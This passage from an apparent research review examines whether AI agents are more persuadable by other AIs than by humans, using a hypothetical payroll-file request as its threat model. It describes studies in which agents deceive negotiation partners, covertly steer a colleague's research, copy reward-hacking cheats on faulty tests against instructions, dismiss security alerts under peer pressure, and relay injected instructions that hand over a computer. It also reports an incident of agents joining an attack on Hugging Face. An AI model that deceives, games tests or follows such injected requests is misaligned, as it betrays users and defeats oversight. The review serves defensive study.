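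These tests differ from an attack on a defender because the peers never argued or asked for anything, the model replied only once, and a wrong answer broke no rule. A real attack may also come from one speaker rather than seven. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the larger ones conformed less because they could solve more of the questions. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which gives an attacker another reason to make a case unclear.

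### Trust in ratings and trust in bets

People often distrust an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms a human expert, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested whether language models share this aversion and got opposite results from two methods.

In the first experiment, run in mid-2024, eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. On average, every model rated the human expert higher, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" (LLM stands for large language model) widened the gap. If a defender behaved as these ratings suggest, a hostile AI would do best to hide that it was an AI.

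In the other method, models bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm to predict the next case correctly. They first saw ten past predictions by each, along with what had actually happened. One predictor was 90 percent accurate and the other 50 percent. The human and the algorithm had the better record equally often, so a model that relied only on the records would have chosen each half the time. Instead, models chose the algorithm more often on all six tasks, and did so about 70 percent of the time when the task was to predict student performance or whether an offender would reoffend. They showed no consistent preference when both predictors were algorithms, so the layout of the prompt does not explain the result.

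The regression that Bo and colleagues fitted to the bets implies that, on a typical task, the smaller model in each family bet on the better predictor about 78 percent of the time when that was the algorithm, but only 31 percent when it was the human. These models had rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, yet they usually bet against the human even when the evidence showed that the human predicted better.

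The researchers repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The stated preference for humans disappeared. Average ratings for the human and the algorithm were about equal, and the only significant difference, in GPT-5, favored the algorithm. In all six models, however, the algorithm got the higher of the two ratings more often than would be expected by chance.

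The newer models were also far better at betting. By the same calculation, the smaller ones chose the better predictor about 98 percent of the time when it was the algorithm and 93 percent when it was the human. The remaining difference is just short of statistical significance. Most of the improvement seems to come from reading the records correctly. In the regression, the coefficient for the algorithm label fell only from 2.04 to 1.46, but a bias of that size changes few decisions when the evidence is clear to the model. Such a bias may also change few decisions for a defender that understands its policy well.

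The two methods differ in the form of the question, but the bets also came with a track record and the ratings did not, so the models may have been responding to the extra information. Bo and colleagues accept that this makes a direct comparison difficult. Trusting a forecast is also different from obeying a request. A hospital might rely on an algorithm to predict heart disease without letting it decide who may read the patients' files.

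### Labels on writing

*The human-authorship halo*, the study of literary style mentioned earlier, found that models had no preference between human and AI passages when the passages were unlabeled, but strongly favored those labeled as human. The human passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus ride in 99 different ways. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of two passages better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney dialect.

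With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be human-written, the models chose it 64.1 percent of the time. The same swap raised the rate among people from 47.8 to 61.5 percent. All 13 models reacted more strongly to the swap than people did.

The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so the models might have favored Queneau because he is famous. The researchers checked this by using the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then labels describing an award-winning AI and an unnamed human. The pattern held both times, and also in a larger experiment in which 14 models judged passages by one another. In that experiment, swapping the labels raised the share of AI passages chosen from 39.9 to 65.7 percent.

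The models' explanations changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien words in Queneau's science fiction passage when it was labeled as human-written, and called the same words excessive when it was labeled as AI-written. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may be rationalizations rather than the reasons for their choices.

One of the 30 exercises, a lipogram written without the letter "e", resembles a defender's job because anyone can check whether the text follows the rule. The human version followed it, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Models chose the faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the AI label (12 of 31). The samples are small, and language models are bad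 at noticing individual letters, so many of them may have missed the violations. But if either label made models more lenient about the broken rule, it was the human one, which is the opposite of what someone worried about hostile AI would expect.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

The experiments described so far mostly contrast AI with humans. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the judge itself and other AIs. To prevent differences in writing style from affecting the scores, the experiment had ten recent models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt attributed each selection either to the judge or to "another language model", and half of these attributions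 were false.

The label affected the judges' scores, but who had really made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections they believed were their own, by 0.43 points on average. Chae and colleagues also compared the labeled scores with scores the same judges had given without any label. The label "another language model" significantly lowered eight judges' scores and raised none. It barely changed the scores of the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although both raised their scores for work they believed was theirs.

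This experiment had no human label, so the judges might have marked humans down even more. It does show that judges don't favor a speaker just for being an AI, which agrees with the finding that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models showed little favor toward GPT peers.

Chae and colleagues then repeated the test with research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and the scores for novelty and excitement by similar amounts, but it lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. These effects are small, but they mean that the same label on the same text can raise some scores and lower others, depending on what the judge is asked to rate.

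### Humans as outsiders

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, studied how agents treat others rather than how they judge them. They put 64 agents into groups with arbitrary names and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7, the middle one, was roughly neutral, and lower numbers favored the agent's own group over the other group. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

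The researchers used three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When both groups consisted of agents, the average choices were 4.7, 4.2 and 2.8, and favoritism was strongest where the outsider lost the least per point gained. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the averages rose to between 6.7 and 7.0 and the favoritism disappeared.

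The bias came back when the researchers undermined the agents' belief that they were dealing with humans by tampering with the information the agents stored about the situation. Under the more effective form of tampering, the average choice fell to 3.1 and 2.8 for two of the payoff sets, which was at least as biased as among agents, and to 6.3 for the third. A simple filter that kept unverified claims about identity out of the stored information removed the bias again.

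The results are narrower than the title, which suggests that AI agents side with one another against humans. In the agents-only condition, the victims of the favoritism were also AI agents. The agents treated humans equally while they believed them to be human, and stopped when they came to think the humans were simulated. A hostile AI from outside the group would therefore have done better to pose as a human. It is also unclear how far the agents thought of themselves as AIs, since their instructions told them to play students at a boarding school.

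This kind of favoritism can occur without an explicit label. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) defines groups by how similar the agents' assigned personas are, and Soffer and colleagues report that its agents adopted wrong answers more often from peers who resembled them. Favoritism can also be hard to detect, because a log of the payroll agent's work might show a normal number of releases and refusals even if the agent was releasing files to its own kind and refusing everyone else. An auditor would have to check each decision against who made the request.

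### What a bare label does when something is at stake

In Wang and colleagues' game, as in most experiments of this type, the agent making the decision had nothing to lose. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether that matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small groups with arbitrary names. In one version, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself, so giving points to others left it with fewer.

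When the agents could not keep any points, the group label alone typically produced six to nine points of favoritism. When they could, the median among the twelve models with a sizable effect fell from about six points to about two. Small changes in wording also mattered. In one test, deleting a sentence that reminded the agent it would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter. Chen thinks that models act out their group membership when they are asked to choose between two groups and have nothing to lose, and that they mostly stop once the choice affects what they keep.

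The agents responded more to what they had seen others do than to the label. After ten rounds in which group members favored one another, most of the models showed strong favoritism even when it was costly, and extended it to strangers with their group's label. When Chen wrote a false history in which the agent's own group had favored outsiders, all fifteen OpenAI models favored outsiders too. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, eleven of the fifteen sided with the outsider, while the four smallest sided with their group.

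The newest models barely reacted to a group label alone. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no effect in either version of the game. Astra was still open to social influence, since it responded strongly to a made-up history of conflict between the groups. Chen's labels were arbitrary team names, so "AI" and "human" might still affect these models. A defender also has no points of its own at stake and is instead protecting other people's data, such as a payroll file. But if labels have less effect whenever a decision has consequences, experiments without consequences will overstate that effect.

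Chen's findings also suggest how favoritism could build up between agents that work together for a long time. Chen describes earlier 500-turn simulations in which agents' trust in their own group reinforced itself. A hostile agent or a patient human could exploit this by behaving well for weeks before asking for the file.

### Why the direction changes

The table sets the results side by side.

| What the model had to do | Which source gained |
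|---|---|
| Answer a question after seeing its peers' answers | AI over human, with the AIs described as "like you" |
| The same, with reasoning first | No clear difference |
| Rate its trust, 2024 models | Human expert over algorithm |
| Rate its trust, 2026 models | Algorithm, by a little |
| Bet on a forecaster | Algorithm, clearly in 2024 and doubtfully in 2026 |
| Choose the passage that better fits a style | Human over AI |
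| Score a set of story elements | The judge itself over "another language model" |
| Divide points between two groups | Its own group over other agents, but not over humans |

A single general attitude toward AI cannot explain all of these results. Deference to humans, which post-training might teach, would explain the literary result and the fair treatment of humans in the points game, but not why the models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed an AI majority more than a human one. Loyalty to other AIs would explain that result, but not why models mostly gave lower scores to "another language model".

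The pattern makes more sense if a label carries several kinds of information and the task determines which of them matters. One kind is group membership, since "AI assistant like you" places the speaker in the model's group and "another language model" places it outside, although both describe an AI. Another is competence, since models have read a great deal of human writing in which computers are good at forecasting and bad at art. *The human-authorship halo* cites research showing that people trust algorithms with objective forecasts but not with matters of taste. A model that had absorbed this view would bet on the algorithm and prefer the human's prose without favoring either group as such. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and it does not obviously account for the lower feasibility scores that judges gave to proposals they believed were their own.

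A defender also needs a third kind of information, the sender's authority. When a message asks for the payroll file, the defender mainly needs to know whether the sender has a right to it. The label "human" might be evidence of that right, because managers are human and the policy requires a manager's sign-off. The label "audit agent" might be too, if the company really uses such agents. None of these experiments measured authority, because the peers, forecasters and authors in them never asked the model for anything.

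These experiments therefore don't reliably show whether a defender would be easier or harder to persuade if it knew the speaker was an AI. It would be a mistake to add the 5.6-point gap from the peer experiment to a hostile AI's chances of getting the file, or to subtract the penalty from the literary experiment. Which result applies depends on whether the defender treats the request as a matter of membership, competence or authority, and the wording of its instructions could change that. The size of the effect is also in doubt, because it was small or uncertain when models reasoned first and when they could read the evidence well, and a team label alone had almost no effect on the newest models.

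An effect whose direction varies can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI label raises the chance of release by three percentage points for half of all defenders and lowers it by three for the other half. The average effect is zero, but an attacker that can find out which kind of defender it faces can use the label only when it helps. It then gains three points with half of the defenders and loses nothing with the rest. Labels are easy to fake, so a human attacker could do the same.

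## Experiments in which one model tries to change another's mind

The peers in the label experiments never argued for their answers, but a hostile agent would. In several studies from 2026, researchers let models argue, bargain or work side by side, and measured how much one influenced another. The results also matter for prediction, because if a model's certainty or size doesn't predict how easily other models will sway it, it would be surprising if its preference between two product descriptions did.

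### One exchange with a dissenting peer

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) limited each disagreement between two models to a single exchange. The models separately judged whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no, or whether a remark was sarcastic, and each explained its answer. When they disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw its own answer again alongside the other's answer and explanation, then chose again. The researchers used about 239,000 short texts and seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

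They repeated each step ten times so that they could measure persuasion as a change in probability. If y is the label that the speaker favors, then

shift = p(listener chooses y after reading the speaker) − p(listener chooses y alone)

Suppose a listener calls a remark sarcastic in one of ten tries before reading the speaker's explanation and in eight of ten afterward, a shift of 0.7. The influence score averages such shifts on a scale from 0, where the speaker has no effect, to 1, where the listener always reverses its answer. Laustsen and colleagues counted negative shifts separately because in those cases the listener became more likely to give its first answer.

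Most pairs of models had influence scores above 0.5, and some exceeded 0.75. Listeners held firmly to their positions about 7 percent of the time on positive and negative statements and about 15 percent of the time on sarcasm. Changing their minds was sometimes reasonable, because a second opinion is evidence. Listeners' accuracy improved after the exchange on sarcasm, the hardest task, but generally fell on the easiest task.

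### Certainty and size

Laustsen and colleagues found that models that labeled texts more consistently tended to be easier to sway. They measured certainty as the share of texts that a model, working alone, labeled the same way all ten times. Its rank correlation with susceptibility was 0.61. Gemma 3 27B was consistent on about 98 percent of the sarcasm texts, yet its average influence score as a listener on that task was 0.89, the highest of any model. GPT-OSS 20B gave inconsistent labels on 58 percent of the same texts and was the hardest to sway, at 0.28.

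The correlation is based on only the four models in the full comparison. The consistency may also have come from a default answer rather than confidence. Roughly half of the remarks were sarcastic, but Gemma always gave the same label to more than 90 percent of them. A model with a strong default answer and little basis for it will look certain until it is given an argument for changing. A defender that refuses by default could look just as firm in a test without arguments.

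Size was no better a predictor of persuasiveness. Larger models appeared more persuasive overall, but mostly because of pairs in which a model faced a copy of itself. When a large and a small model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were about as persuasive as the large ones or more so, while the small Qwen model was less persuasive. Average scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10).

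Even a listener's susceptibility depended on the prompt setup. Qwen2.5 72B seemed hard to persuade when paired with Llama 3.3 70B on sarcasm, with an influence score of 0.13. When the researchers stopped showing Qwen its own earlier answer, the score rose to 0.76. The same change made no difference to Llama. A defender that can see its earlier refusal might therefore hold out better than one that can't, although this study did not involve refusals.

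The models were compressed versions of open-weight models, and the newest commercial models may behave differently. The listener also had nothing to protect when relabeling a remark.

### Bargaining over a meeting

Smith and colleagues gave both models a user's interests to defend. In their scheduling test, two assistants had up to twelve turns to agree on a meeting time for their users. Each user preferred some times, could accept others and found the rest inconvenient. The researchers told one assistant, the attacker, either to negotiate fairly or to use a particular kind of influence to get its way. The attacker earned one point if its user got a preferred time, half a point if the time was acceptable, and nothing if the time was inconvenient or the assistants failed to agree.

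| Attacker's instructions | Got its preferred slot | Settled on an acceptable slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |

Attackers told to persuade won their preferred slot far more often than fair negotiators did, but their average score did not improve because more than a third of the negotiations broke down. These attackers moved off their preferred slot in only 19 to 38 percent of runs, depending on the target, while fair negotiators did so in nearly every run. Some targets may therefore have given in because the attacker refused to move, regardless of its arguments.

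Some targets were much easier to persuade than others. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted the attacker's preferred slot in 62 percent of the persuasion runs and Gemma 4 31B in 47 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in only about 1 percent. Sonnet offered a compromise in 94 percent of its runs, and the attackers mostly turned it down. However, attackers instructed to deceive got their preferred slot from Sonnet in 53 percent of runs. A defender that passes a test of resistance to argument may therefore still fail when the attacker invents facts.

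### Steering a colleague's research

In the other peer-to-peer test, two agents researched how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. They shared files and a forum but could not message each other directly. The attacker's hidden goal was to make the other agent drop its assigned line of research for a different one, and its instructions forbade making up facts. Another model then read the other agent's work and scored how far its direction had shifted, from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.5 as a change of direction.

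Across all pairs, the hidden goal raised the rate of such changes by an average of 21.4 percentage points over runs in which the attacker simply did its own research. The increase varied greatly between pairs, and the table gives it for each one, in percentage points.

| Attacker | Target: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 Mini | Target: Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 | 44 | 4 |
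| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 59 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 35 | 42 | 23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 | 36 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 7 | −9 |

Opus 4.7 was the most effective attacker against Sonnet 4.6 but barely moved Grok 4.1, which Sonnet moved easily. A model's average persuasiveness would not have been enough to predict these results.

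In this test, the speaker mattered more than the listener. The attackers' averages range from about 0 to 56 points, and the targets' only from 11 to 26. Laustsen and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because their speakers were only explaining an answer, while the attackers here were pursuing a goal over many sessions. With only three targets, differences between listeners were also less likely to appear.

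Sonnet 4.6 is the hardest model to rank by vulnerability, because a single score would be badly wrong for either the scheduling test or the research test. Persuasion almost never made it give up its slot in the scheduling test, where it was guarding its user's interest against someone who openly wanted something else. But it was about as easy to redirect as GPT-5.4 Mini in the research test, where it was reading what looked like a colleague's findings.

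Attackers also did better with more time. In a pilot with Sonnet attacking GPT-5.4 Mini, the target changed direction in 20 percent of the 15 runs that lasted eight sessions and 64 percent of the 207 that lasted sixteen. There were too few short runs for a precise comparison, but the result fits the expectation that repeated turns favor the attacker.

However, the target was free to change direction, and in one of the three scenarios it was told to explore freely. The study's reviewing tests are closer to a defender's job. In those tests, every attacking model turned some rejections into approvals, often by making false claims even though its instructions prohibited this.

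### Models facing their own kind

If a model's self-preference carried over to persuasion, an attacker should do especially well against a defender running on the same model. Three models in the research test served as both attacker and target, which gives all nine possible pairs. When each model attacked itself, changes of direction rose by 62, 0 and 23 points, an average of 28. The six mixed pairs averaged 32. Subtracting the mixed average from the same-model average, as Žatuchin did for the product choices, gives a same-model premium of about −4 points.

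This is no evidence that models are better at persuading copies of themselves, and only very weak evidence that they aren't. There are only three same-model pairs, and in one of them the attacker, GPT-5.4 Mini, hardly persuaded any model. Sonnet's 62 points against itself are little evidence of an advantage, because it did almost as well against GPT-5.4 Mini.

The scheduling test has only one same-model pair, in which Sonnet played both sides. Instructions to persuade had no effect on the attacker's score in that pair. Sonnet was also a mild attacker against the other targets and an unusually firm target against every attacker, so the lack of effect probably has nothing to do with the two sides being copies.

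In the labeling experiment, whether a copy of a model influenced it more than other models did depended on the model. A copy of GPT-OSS 20B influenced it more, and other models' influence scores were 17 to 79 percent lower, depending on the task. A copy of Llama 3.3 70B influenced it less, and other models' scores were 13 to 27 percent higher. These differences could come from the texts rather than the partner. Two copies of a model can disagree only about a text the model labels inconsistently, so the same-model comparisons used only such texts, while the mixed comparisons also included texts that each model labeled consistently.

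### From opinions to actions

Relabeling a remark changes a model's stated view, but a defender causes harm only by acting. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a changed opinion affects what an agent does later. The agent gave its view on a controversial topic, such as climate geoengineering, and then read another model's argument for the opposite view. It committed to the new view in its own words, then did an unrelated task, either writing a program or researching a question on the web. In comparison runs, the agent had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, or no earlier conversation. Most of the work used GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model.

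After the persuasive conversation, agents spent 56 percent longer on web research than after the neutral one (96 seconds against 61) and visited slightly more websites (2.4 against 2.1). They wrote a program in about half the time they took after the neutral conversation. The researchers call this effect persuasion propagation, but persuasion may not be the cause. Agents with no earlier conversation behaved much like those that had read an argument, spending 83 seconds on web research and visiting 2.5 websites, so the neutral conversation may have changed the agents' behavior instead. Web activity was also higher after an argument whether or not the agent had changed its mind.

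Jeong and colleagues then compared agents with different assigned personalities to see whether those that changed their opinions more often also shifted their behavior more. They found no reliable relation on any of their measures. One possible reason is that the measure of opinion was noisy enough to hide a real relation. GPT-4.1 nano had a lasting change of view in 52 percent of trials even without a persuasion tactic, compared with 63 to 69 percent with one.

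A more basic limit in applying this result to defenders is that the opinions had nothing to do with the later tasks, so persuaded agents had no particular action to take. By contrast, an agent persuaded that the sign-off rule doesn't apply to auditors has an obvious next step. The study gives good reason not to treat a change in stated opinion as a measure of changed behavior, but it doesn't test whether an agent acts on a belief that directly concerns its task.

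### Cheating by example

Agents can also change what they do without anyone arguing for the change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

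Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's work and saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent did. Seeing an accepted cheat changed what the agents did, and cheating broke an explicit rule.

Agents were no more likely to follow the cheater's example when the cheater also recommended the approach in a chat message. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. If this carries over to the payroll file, a log showing that other agents had released files without a sign-off might be more persuasive than any plea about auditors.

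Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows agents a method, and there is evidence for both. Agents who worked alone and had seen no one cheat still cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents with an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions cheated in 4 of 68. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

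How often a model cheated without an example did not reliably predict how often it cheated after seeing one. With no accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17 percent. With one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated more often than Terra, 86 percent of the time compared with 58. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This difference between Claude and the GPT models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

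### Forecasting a group from its own logs

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) successfully predicted how a group of agents would respond to attackers before any attack took place. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B monitored security alerts, and each had to escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in pairs and remembered their last five partners' choices. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

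The forecast uses only the logs from the peaceful rounds. Let g(d) be the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its five remembered partners did so. If k of the N agents are attackers and the honest agents dismiss at rate m, an agent's partners dismiss at the rate

φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N

The chance of remembering exactly d dismissals then follows from φ, and the honest agents' own rate must satisfy

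m = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to pick d partners out of five. The forecast is the value of m that makes the two equations agree. With four attackers it is 0.654. Honest agents then see their partners dismiss the alert about 77 percent of the time, and this pushes their own rate up to 65 percent.

The measured rate was 0.658. With two attackers, the forecast was 0.599 and the measured rate was 0.606. With five, the forecast was 0.680 and the measured rate was 0.685. The rates varied so little that a constant guess of 0.65 would also have met the researchers' standard for success, an error of at most 0.05, so the forecasts' accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The same method's predictions for groups of 24 and 48 agents were also acceptable, though they tended to be slightly too high.

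Testing one agent alone predicted group behavior much less well on this borderline alert. A forecast built from a single agent's responses to made-up histories overestimated the group's normal dismissal rate by 0.18. A lone agent also dismissed two nearly identical alerts at rates only 0.04 apart. Groups dismissed them at rates 0.28 apart, and more often dismissed the alert that the lone agent had dismissed less often.

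The single-agent test did better when an explicit policy said that nobody could dismiss an alert with a missing audit record. It closely predicted how the honest agents would respond to six attackers that dismissed the alert without comment. This case is the most like the payroll file, and the result suggests that testing a defender alone is more useful when a rule settles the decision. But when the attackers added an argument, dismissals rose, and the forecast from the logs, which counts other agents' choices but not the effect of their arguments, missed the new rate by 0.039.

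Magistrali and Shani tested one small model, and their prompt instructed the agents to conform by offering points for matching a partner. When they tried to calibrate the method on Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, the results varied too little to forecast anything. Still, the forecast worked because it used a direct measure of how the agents respond to one another. A kettle test doesn't measure that response, so it would predict influence only if a preference for AI-written text correlated with it, and none of these studies measured both in the same models.

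### No human speaker for comparison

All of these experiments show models influencing models, but none tests the same messages coming from a human. They can therefore show that a model is persuadable, but not that it is more easily persuaded by AI than by humans.

Laustsen and colleagues came closest to separating the message from its source. They took a disagreement between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B and swapped the answers, so that each listener saw its own explanation as the peer's view and the peer's explanation as its own. Llama's influence score fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and GPT-OSS's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models gave more weight to the explanations GPT-OSS had written, even when the prompt credited them to Llama. The researchers conclude that content mattered more than whose view it was. Since a model wrote every explanation, the experiment doesn't test how much weight the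 listeners would have given to a human's.

One of Vaid's comparisons resembles the kettle test. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. This could be a preference for AI-written text affecting a forbidden action, as the message-level prediction requires. But the cheats were different pieces of code, and the agents' versions may have been easier to reuse. Telling these explanations apart would require rewriting each cheat in the other style without changing how it works. In the same experiment, agents copied an identical cheat in all 84 cases when the record credited it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Again, no version credited it to a person.

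The other designs leave the same gap. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, models wrote all the attackers' messages, and no condition attributed the same words to a person. Jeong and colleagues used only model-written arguments. Magistrali and Shani gave the attackers the title of senior expert in their main test of arguments and did not run a version without it. That title might suggest a human or just someone with authority.

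*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same position on a moral dilemma to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. Older models committed to the position far more often when it appeared to be their own earlier judgment, and the effect was much weaker in newer models. The user's channel also carries authority, so a fair test of an AI persuader would put a human colleague and an AI colleague in the same channel.

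A test of whether models trust AI colleagues more than other sources would also need to make the sources equally credible. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed one false claim to several sources and found that an apparently reliable outside source moved models far more often than the user's own belief did. It also varied the source's stated record of past accuracy while keeping the claim the same. Without such a control, a model that trusts AI colleagues more might only be assuming that they are better informed.

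Adding a condition in which attackers are presented as human assistants could change how the existing results should be interpreted. If those attackers also won their preferred slot in about 36 percent of negotiations, the scheduling result would reflect easily swayed targets and persistent bargaining, and a company would gain nothing by treating messages from AIs with extra suspicion. A rate of only 10 percent would make the existing 36 percent strong evidence for the source-level prediction.

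## Security tests of agents that act on other agents' requests

Security tests give an agent a request it should refuse, so they resemble the payroll request more closely than a dispute over a remark or a meeting time does. Some vary who delivers the request, which is relevant to the source-level prediction. Others compare human-written and model-written attacks, which is relevant to the message-level prediction.

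### One harmful instruction, delivered three ways

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would carry out an instruction that let an outsider take over the agent's computer. When a user gave the instruction directly, 17 of the models carried it out. When the agent came across it in a document while answering an innocent user's question, 15 did. When one agent read the document and passed the instruction to a second agent, which had the tools to carry it out, all 18 did.

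Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and relax the safeguards they apply to people. If they are right, their result would be the best evidence yet for the source-level prediction, because the agents took a harmful action instead of only stating an opinion.

However, the percentages count models, not attempts. Each model faced six versions of the instruction, up to three times each, and the researchers counted it as vulnerable if even one attempt succeeded. By that standard, nearly every model fails in every setting, so differences between settings are hard to detect. One model, Llama 4, accounts for the gap between users and peers, and three models, Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for the gap between documents and peers. Even if the delivery made no difference, three models whose results differed between the two settings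 would all differ in the same direction one time in four.

Comparing the settings on only the version of the instruction that did best overall gives the claim somewhat more support. That version succeeded with all 18 models when a peer passed it on. Its success rate across all three settings was 85 percent, which implies about 78 percent for the other two combined. Peer delivery probably worked better in this setup, but the reason is much less clear.

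### A peer that gives the orders

The researchers argue that they isolated trust between agents because each agent's internal structure stayed the same. But other things changed along with the sender.

| Who delivered the instruction | Models that carried it out | Receiving agent's job | Manipulative wording included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 | Serve the user | Yes |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 | Answer the user's question | Yes |
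| A peer agent | 18 of 18 | Carry out the peer's instructions | No |

The most important difference is the receiving agent's job, which was only to carry out what the other agent asked. The "peer" was really its boss. The peer's messages came through a channel with the kind of authority a user normally has, while a retrieved document should have none. Comparing documents with peers therefore changes the sender's identity and the channel's authority at once.

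The user's message and the document also surrounded the instruction with text meant to pressure the model, which may have put some models on their guard, while the peer passed on the instruction alone. The receiving agent never saw the document, so it had no way to tell that the instruction came from an untrustworthy source. The origin would have been just as hidden if a human colleague had forwarded the same instruction.

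A smaller test in the same study also counts against a general trust in peers. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant for one narrow task. All three still carried out the harmful instruction when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from a peer agent. The receiving agent picked out the part of the message that fitted its task and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, all three obeyed the peer again. If models simply trusted other agents, changing the tool should not have made the peer the least successful sender.

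The researchers also offer an explanation unrelated to AI senders, which they call "capability implies permission". They suggest that an agent treats having a tool for a task as permission to do it. Five models carried out the user's instruction even after recognizing that it was malicious.

People can get similar results by asking agents directly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers made various requests of agents they did not own. The agents complied with most of the requests, handing over 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. The study did not include matching requests from AI senders, so it can't show whether agents comply more often with people or with other AIs.

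Testing the same request under four conditions would separate the effect of the sender's identity from the effect of its authority. The sender would be either a person or an AI agent, and the receiving agent's instructions would either put that sender in charge or give it no authority. If models trust AI as such, the AI sender should succeed more often at both levels of authority. If they obey whoever is in charge, only the level of authority should matter. Lupinacci and colleagues tested an AI in charge, but not a person in the same position passing on the same bare instruction.

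In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned channel during a cybersecurity evaluation, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, which Greenblatt summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident shows that agents can coordinate harmful work without permission, but not how much of the coordination came from peer influence rather than a shared goal, or whether the same messages would have worked as well coming from people.

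### Rank between agents

If the peer's instructions worked because the peer was in charge, rank should affect compliance even when nobody mentions AI. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* by giving agents human jobs. They used 14 pairs of jobs of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a chief financial officer and an accountant, with about ten pairs of detailed characters for each. Human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5 percent of the character pairs they checked.

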